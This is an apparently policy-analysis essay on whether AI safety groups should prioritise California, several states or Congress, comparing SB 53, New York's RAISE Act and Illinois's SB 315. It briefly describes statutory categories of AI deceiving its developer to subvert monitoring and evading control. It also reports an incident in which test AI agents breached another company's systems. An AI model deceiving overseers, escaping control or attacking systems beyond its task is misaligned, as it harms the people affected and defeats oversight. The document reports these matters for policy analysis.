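# Should AI safety groups put California legislation first?

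## California's frontier AI law and the choice facing safety groups

AI safety groups are nonprofits that try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some lobby for binding rules on the companies that build the most capable models. A group with three or four policy staff has to decide whether to spend the coming year in Sacramento, California's capital, split its staff among several state capitals, or go to Washington. A single bill can take up most of a small team's year, so the group is largely deciding which work to give up.

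The Sacramento-first strategy puts most policy effort into California's legislature and governor, aiming for legal duties that bind the leading developers nationwide. SB 53, the frontier AI law California enacted in 2025, came out of this kind of work. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

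A group following a several-state strategy seeks similar or complementary frontier AI laws in several states at once. There are few enough AI safety bills for a small team to follow. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in 2025, including a dozen AI safety bills in nine states.

The Washington-first strategy puts most policy effort into Congress and federal agencies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers one reason to prefer it, arguing that federal agencies should have authority to start formal standard setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

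A group can mix these priorities. It might keep most of its staff in Sacramento and still comment on a federal bill, or share its California bill text with an ally in another state. In practice, it has to decide where its next hire or next free month would do the most good.

### Who counts as a frontier developer, and who may regulate one

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts without a separate system for each task. A deployer, by contrast, uses a model in its own products or services, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies do it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

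States have broad power to protect their residents' health and safety, including by regulating companies that do business within their borders. Congress has power over commerce between the states, which includes most of what a large AI company does. Either can legislate without waiting for the other, so the same model may be subject to both California and federal law. Where the two conflict, the Constitution gives priority to federal law.

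Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws, when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals, or when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it excludes state regulation. Preemption normally comes from a statute or an agency rule issued under one. A president's instruction to the executive branch does not cancel a state law by itself. The executive order of 11 December 2025, which Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws* summarizes, tells federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws, but a court challenge still needs a legal basis to succeed.

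How much a federal law displaces state law depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as California does with the federal minimum wage. A ceiling forbids states to go further. Federal law fixes the health warnings on cigarette packs, for example, and no state may require different ones. Congress can also bar state rules without replacing them. Republican lawmakers tried and failed to do this in 2025 with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*).

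Under a federal floor, California could keep its stricter rules, and safety groups' work in Sacramento would keep its value. A weak federal ceiling would undo that work on the subjects it covered. A strict ceiling is harder to judge because it could give the whole country stronger protection than California has now, but it would prevent any state from improving on it later.

Supporters of a Sacramento-first strategy hope for the California effect, in which a California rule spreads beyond the state because companies or other governments adopt it. A company may find one safety process for the whole country cheaper than a separate one for California, and other legislatures may copy a bill that has already passed.

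When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi et al. (2026), finds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Brookings considers it unlikely that companies will maintain different safety practices in different states.

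### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full in an unofficial copy, uses two thresholds to determine who has which obligations.

California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and the definition doesn't mention the location of the company's headquarters or data centers. More models will exceed this threshold as computing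 gets cheaper. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of around 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030, if the trends of 2025 hold.

The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

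Nearly all of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
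- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices. It also excludes slower or more scattered harms, however large their total, because the damage must come from a single incident.

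The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, among them the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

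Each company decides what its framework should conclude. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the approach as "very light-touch" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can address the subject of outside assessors by saying it uses none. The provision has force because breaking a published commitment violates state law. Ziosi explains that legislators might want this design because rules written too early may entrench policies that do not work, and rules written too late leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use in later laws.

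Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is short and covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-related material if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

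Companies disclose less to the public about models they use only internally. A large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for these models to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. The public does not see the summaries.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

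- unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that subverts controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

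Deception is the only item on the list that a company must report before anyone is harmed. A company does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights alone, or an escape from a test environment that injures no one, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way described. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized summary of them each year.

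The law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate if they do. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These sections don't protect contractors or employees in other roles, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to all employees.

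The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, lists four grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The section applies only to large frontier developers, for which $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under this section.

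The Assembly committee lists the tougher provisions that legislators gave up to meet opponents' objections. Earlier versions of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million, and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, with the first set due by 1 January 2027, but any change needs a new statute. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department asked for public comments on the compute and revenue thresholds until June 2026.

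### Cities below, Congress above

SB 53 itself preempts any rule that a California city, county or local agency has adopted since 1 January 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies operate, therefore cannot add requirements on that subject, and a safety group has nothing to gain by asking it to.

The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. It also lets developers follow a federal equivalent of California's incident reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer must then declare that it will follow those federal standards. After that, meeting them counts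 as compliance in California, even if the developer sends no report to the state, and failing to meet them also violates California law.

The statute allows this substitution only for incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports. Removing those requirements would take preemption by federal law, a successful lawsuit or a new California statute. Tran calls the arrangement "cooperative AI federalism" and describes it more broadly, as a way for federal rules to satisfy state requirements in general.

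### From the 2024 veto to December 2026

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and it became law on 29 September. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

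The governor's position has since changed. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI models that had gone out of control, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The recommendations that followed on 18 November go well beyond SB 53. They include state-set safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research behind more capable AI systems with little or no human input (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

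None of these recommendations is law. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

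The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute.

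## The case for putting California first

The argument for putting California first rests on five claims that its supporters make, separately or together:

1. The leading developers are based in California.
2. One legislature and one governor can act there when Congress does not.
3. The state has already enacted a frontier AI law, which advocates can build on.
4. Later laws elsewhere copy California's.
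5. Few safety advocates work in Sacramento, so an extra one makes more difference there.

If all five claims are true, a small group probably gets more from a year of work in Sacramento than from a year anywhere else. But the evidence is much better for some claims than for others, and people who accept all five can still want quite different things from the state.

### The evidence for the five premises

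OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are within an hour's drive. Local politicians meet people who build AI and people who worry about it. Scott Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 after attending "A.I. salons" in the city, according to a New York Times account quoted in the blog Astral Codex Ten's history of the bill. But Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047 as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, attributed the state's power over the companies mainly to the size of California's market, and he mentioned New York, Texas and Florida as other very large markets. If he is right, the companies' location is a weaker reason to prefer California than it first appears.

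On 13 September 2026, the Speaker of the U.S. House, Mike Johnson, said on two Sunday television programs that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). California's legislature, by contrast, had just passed another batch of AI bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026) describes measures on chatbots, health care, advertising and employment. One would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the output of an automated system, a ban that no other state has.

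Many of those bills regulate businesses that use AI. They are good evidence that California can pass AI laws, but weaker evidence that it will put costly duties on the companies that train frontier models. The record on such duties is one veto and one signature. Congress may also change. Johnson spoke before the November midterm elections. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that voters in those elections largely backed candidates who favored AI safety.

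California has added little to SB 53 since 2025. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer laws on outside checks. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organizations, which assess AI models or developers for safety. A company later sued over AI harm can cite such an assessment in court, although it does not settle liability. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, and Moses concludes that SB 53 is still the only California law that does much about frontier risk. Advocates in California do still start with a legal definition of a frontier developer and a state office that already receives incident reports.

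AEI found that the laws New York and Illinois have passed cover the same main subjects as California's: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It is less clear how much these states copied California, since New York's bill was already under way when SB 53 was signed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, treated the signing as the end of a race between the two. Calvin thought many opponents of SB 1047 fought a fairly modest bill so hard because they expected other states to follow if California went first.

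The claim that few advocates work in Sacramento rests on thin evidence. Moses repeats an estimate that 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in the state. Moses could name only two organizations, Encode and Fathom, that focus on extreme risks and have people shaping California policy, and asked readers to point out others. If the estimate is about right, a group that sends three people increases the total by a fifth. That increase would matter a lot if more advocates would change which bills pass, but not much if the outcome depends on the governor. The advantage could also shrink quickly, because Newsom's November recommendations have given every group in the field a reason to consider working in Sacramento.

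### The groups behind the two bills

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three. This account of their roles comes from Astral Codex Ten, whose history of the bill draws on anonymous supporters and openly takes their side. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm is the Action Fund, probably supplied technical expertise. Encode Justice, founded by a group of teenagers, brought a youth movement and later recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit from outside the AI safety community, wanted a public computing cluster called CalCompute, where academics could train socially useful models. The sponsors combined this proposal with the AI safety groups' proposals in one bill.

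The coalition behind SB 1047 did well until Newsom vetoed the bill. The Assembly had passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. A poll whose wording both sides had negotiated found Californians in favor by 62 percent to 25. Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to favor it after changes, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Two of the three partners, Encode and Economic Security California Action (the Economic Security Project's arm in the state), returned for SB 53 the next year. Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI legislation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This time the bill became law, but Winshell reported that technology industry lobbying had first weakened it and that its backers had given up safety and liability provisions.

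While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, Calvin described state work as a good choice in its own right. In Calvin's experience, states offered far more opportunity to influence policy than the federal level did. Calvin also argued that government had to act because competition would keep companies from restraining themselves, and that it would act too late if it waited until the danger was obvious. But Calvin recommended state politics in general, even to people in states with no AI industry, so these arguments support working in several states about as well as they support putting California first.

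The sponsors of SB 53 thought the bill worth a large share of their time, but we can't tell from that whether they would have preferred a federal law had one been available. Wiener came closer to describing California as a fallback for when Congress does not act. In Washington in February 2026, he called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

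### A lasting source of rules, or a draft for Congress

Some supporters want California to keep making rules for the whole country. Ziosi and colleagues come close to this view in their Carnegie Endowment report, which argues that how the state carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A group that agreed would stay in Sacramento for years and do much of its work between bills. It would comment on the yearly review of SB 53's definitions and on the criteria for independent verification organizations, which are due by 1 May 2027. It would also try to restore what legislators had cut.

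Accepting a weak law and strengthening it later looks like a reasonable plan. Wiener predicted in February that third-party audits, which SB 1047 had and SB 53 lacks, could return under California's next governor. On 18 September, Newsom himself ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on placing auditors inside the companies. So far, though, the state has only asked for recommendations.

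Other supporters see California's law as a draft for a federal one. Wiener told the same Washington audience that SB 53 would make a good national standard. In November Newsom went further and called his much stricter proposals "a template for how we should be doing it federally," as Rubio-Licht reported. Wiener will soon be able to make the case in Congress. He won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047, is giving up, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

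For a group with this aim, the quality of the California text matters even more, because any weakness in it could become national. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to SB 53 as a federal standard on these grounds. Wiener himself said in February, when the law was a month old, that it was too soon to judge how well it worked. Rubio-Licht doubts that enough of Washington will agree on a California template, because AI companies lobby heavily there, and adds that without a federal framework the rules will apply only in California.

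The two aims can also conflict. If Congress enacted SB 53 nearly word for word as a ceiling on state rules, supporters who wanted a federal draft would get it, but California would no longer be the lasting source of rules that others wanted. A coalition of both groups can work together until a federal negotiator offers that trade. Wiener's election has a smaller effect of the same sort, because it moves an experienced author of frontier AI bills from Sacramento to Congress.

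### California as an emergency brake

A third group of supporters thinks humans could lose control of advanced AI within a year or two. They want California to slow it down before then, and are not interested in what the state's rules might become over a decade. Jurkovic (2026) set out this position in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted on 13 November on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

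The argument starts from Jurkovic's forecast that AI will automate and speed up much of AI research during 2027. If nobody intervenes, the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, is perhaps early 2028. The leading company may not have solved alignment by then, so it may not be able to make such a system reliably do what people intend. Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of the cases where it hasn't, only a pause or aggressive pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, short of a full pause) can prevent catastrophe, and that this has to begin within six to twelve months. If this is right, work that cannot produce results by about November 2027 is much less valuable than it seemed.

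Jurkovic names three promising routes for people without technical skills:

- persuading the AI companies to slow down without government involvement
- lobbying California for a law or an executive order that imposes pacing or a pause
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if a major incident happens within the next six months

The incident would have to be roughly ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over that breach in November. Without an incident that much worse, Jurkovic does not list Washington among the promising places to work.

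So for now, this argument supports putting California ahead of Washington, but not ahead of the companies. A reader could accept every step and still decide to spend the year trying to influence the leadership of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A week later, Shakeel Hashim made a broader argument for the states in the lead essay of *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a weekly briefing from the newsletter Transformer. He addresses people in AI safety who have given up on government because they think time is too short, a position he calls defeatist. He writes that prospects in Congress look grim if only a few months remain, but are far from zero, since two new bills might have a chance and a growing number of members want to ban recursive self-improvement. He says the executive branch can move very fast but is too capricious to rely on. He therefore considers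 the states the "best bet for fast, decisive action."

His evidence is mostly what California did that week. The state published its November recommendations, and the next day Governor-elect Becerra promised to start work on them with the legislature in January. Hashim thinks it very possible that a law based on those recommendations, or a limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research and development, will pass early in 2027. Hashim and colleagues also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who considers the first route on Jurkovic's list, relying on AI companies to slow down by themselves, a terrible plan. Piper also thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can move.

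Hashim's case depends less on the forecast than Jurkovic's does, because California could be the quickest government to act whether superintelligence is one year away or six. But speed is a reason to prefer California only if it matters a great deal, and Hashim too relies on the recent alarm to argue that it does.

### If the forecast is wrong

The alarm comes largely from a 5 November report on how much AI has sped up research inside Anthropic. The report is by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Jurkovic cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who compared this speedup with the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario reaches the present speedup in about March 2027, so on this measure progress is ahead of a forecast that many people had thought extreme.

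Jurkovic's own dates have moved a good deal. An earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, put the median for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could do 95 percent of the remote work that existed in 2022, at the end of 2027. In February 2026 Jurkovic added a note to the post moving the median to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In November, after the METR report, the median went back to about the end of 2027. These changes don't make the present forecast wrong, but they suggest that the next big report could move it again.

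Others who share the alarm give somewhat different odds. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whom Hashim and colleagues quote, sees about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues as it is now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a somewhat under 50% chance that AI will be able to fully take over AI research in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if it still could not by the end of 2028.

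If AI advances more slowly than Jurkovic expects, much of the reason to rank California above Congress disappears, because a federal law that took three years to pass would still arrive in time. Some of the work in Sacramento would keep its value, since a statute passed in a hurry would still be in force, though a later governor might have withdrawn an executive order. Advocates who had told legislators to expect disaster in 2027 would also find it harder to get them to listen in 2029.

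If AI advances faster, California may be too slow as well. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 unless unusual procedures brought it into force sooner. In the worst case, only the companies themselves, or perhaps the president, could act in time. The emergency argument for California is therefore strongest if the emergency comes within a fairly narrow range of dates, when a state would have had time to legislate but Congress would not.

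Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it needs everything to happen in 2027 and has no fallback. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He agrees that work aimed at early dates has special advantages, but he rejects blanket advice to do only what produces results within a year or two, and would rather see people specialize across a portfolio. The portfolio belongs to the field as a whole, so a team of three could reasonably put all its effort into an emergency bill in California, though it would be a mistake for every team to do so.

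### Whether safety rules would slow anything down

Even if California acts in time, it might pass the wrong kind of rule. Just before the November recommendations came out, Moses gave high priority to binding safety standards that a model must meet before release and to more access for outside evaluators. Moses gave lower priority to a state power to shut models down, expecting some version to pass without extra help. Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied that safety requirements were not very interesting. Raemon argued that the next few AI models will not be unsafe, so what matters is slowing down training, and that requirements would probably be "more like a speedbump than a real delay."

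That is a serious objection to the emergency version. A safety standard delays a company only until it passes the tests. If the models of 2027 pass easily and the danger comes from the systems they help to build, the standard will have delayed very little. The objection is weaker against people who want rules for the long term, since they can hope that the standards will be in place when a dangerous model arrives.

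An answer appeared a few days later, though not as a reply to Raemon. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) called the state's recommendations strong enough to delay superintelligence meaningfully, and listed the cap on recursive self-improvement first among them. The post does not estimate how long the delay would be. The number in the title is the activist's estimate of how many phone calls would probably get a law passed, based on a model of messaging campaigns and a state population of about 40 million.

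The cap meets the objection in principle, because it would restrict the use of AI to build better AI whether or not the model had passed a safety test. The limit on research computing that Hashim mentions would work in much the same way. Moses's list of priorities included neither. Raemon's point is therefore a strong argument against an emergency campaign for testing and audits, but a much weaker one against a campaign for a cap that actually constrains developers.

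Such a cap may not be enough on its own. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. But Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. California cannot negotiate one, though a state cap might buy time for the talks and show China that Americans were serious. Safety groups would still need people in Washington to press for the agreement.

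## The case for working in several states

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, its sponsors had no law in another state to fall back on. Supporters of a several-state strategy want to avoid repeating that. If several states have similar laws, a veto, a court defeat or a hostile new governor in one leaves the other states' laws in place. Each state's attorney general can also sue when the others do not. And when Congress considers preemption, more of its members have a law from their own state to defend.

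Passing laws in several states gives more protection if the laws would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three laws has a one in four chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is about one in 64. If the same event would bring down all three, the chance is still one in four. Vetoes and changes of governor in one state are mostly independent of those in another. Court defeats are only partly independent. A ruling against California's officials would not stop New York from enforcing its own law, but a company could use the winning argument in a court in New York. A federal statute could displace every state's law at once.

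Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers wanted to build a national standard out of state laws. The lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market.

Only one of the three laws, SB 53, is in force so far. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### How New York ended up with California's text

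New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed the weaker SB 53. RAISE required companies to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, give them to the authorities, conduct yearly safety reviews and report incidents within 72 hours, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the act to SB 53 because RAISE required the protocols to be reasonable, whereas SB 53 leaves their content to each company.

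Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. She signed only after legislators had agreed to change the act. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity." The legislature passed the agreed changes as a separate bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

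New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's text but kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original act applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, while the amended act uses California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments also cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

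This history complicates the case for both strategies. It is good evidence for the California effect, because a second large state adopted California's wording within months. But New York's original wording was stronger, and once SB 53 existed, Hochul could weaken the bill and describe the result as alignment with California. We can't tell whether, without SB 53, she would have signed the original text or vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

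### The three laws, duty by duty

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. All three laws follow that approach. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost exactly as SB 53 does. The three laws differ in what companies must do and who checks that they do it.

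| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315, as passed by the Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
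| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Disclosure filing and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower sections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
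| Who sues for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York goes furthest on supervision. Its law creates an office inside the state's financial regulator, which large developers pay for in proportional shares. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. More important for safety groups, the office can write regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements. A comparable change in California would usually need another statute. A group with one spare staff member could therefore influence New York's requirements by commenting on a draft rule, without having to pass a bill.

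Some smaller differences also favor New York. Companies there must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. They need the office's agreement to report on the risks of internal models less often than every three months, while a company in California sets its own schedule. But New York's law has none of SB 53's whistleblower protections, and it exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research.

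Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever material is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

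The auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls but does not have to decide whether the framework would keep anyone safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as a check on companies' compliance with their own standards.

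Even so, the audits address a weakness in SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that without outside verification, officials would probably enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases. California's Attorney General has to learn of a broken promise before acting on it, and in Illinois an auditor with access to the company's documents will look for one every year. The companies will probably publish the same framework in all three states, so an Illinois auditor who finds that a company has ignored it could also give California and New York grounds to sue. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the laws as layers of one coherent regime, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding the audits.

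A company that reported an incident to none of the three states would face combined penalties of at most $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. New York's original act alone would have allowed $30 million.

The three laws also treat future federal rules differently. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds that all three let some federal standards stand in for state duties, but in California and New York this covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires copies of the federal reports. Under the Illinois text, a company could satisfy the whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard includes independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or at least as strict. A company that wants relief from Illinois's rules therefore has some reason to accept audits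 in a federal law.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and the Republican-led states

Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. CSIS cites Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, along with the three enacted laws, as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named Michigan's bill, SB 53 and RAISE as the three most significant frontier AI bills since SB 1047. Michigan's bill did not require incident reporting. By November, legislators in Michigan and Illinois had introduced bills requiring audits.

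Neither Michigan nor Massachusetts appears to have enacted its bill. AEI's October 2026 report lists only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws, and Democrats control all three. That is a narrow base of support for a strategy whose supporters hope to make these rules hard for a Republican Congress or president to remove.

Republican-led states are regulating AI, but mostly in areas other than frontier models. The clearest case is companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that two Democratic-controlled states passed laws on them in 2025. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on these or similar systems. Such laws may offer a route to frontier rules. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*,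 which opposes the trend, reports that some states are combining child-safety provisions with frontier mandates, partly to get around Trump's executive order.

The order threatens states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. It did not stop New York or Illinois, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) described states as increasingly doing what Trump had told them not to do. But Democratic governors signed the New York and Illinois laws. A Republican sponsor would have to defy a president of their own party, so a first frontier law in a Republican-led state would probably take more work than a fourth one in a Democratic-led state.

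### Would more state laws make preemption harder?

Frontier laws in New York and Illinois give 43 U.S. House members and four senators a home-state law to defend. With California's 52 representatives and two senators, the total is 95 House members, more than a fifth of the chamber, and six senators. Most of these members are Democrats, however, and many would probably oppose a Republican preemption bill even if their state had no law. The members whose votes might change are mainly Republicans, and most Republicans come from states without a frontier law.

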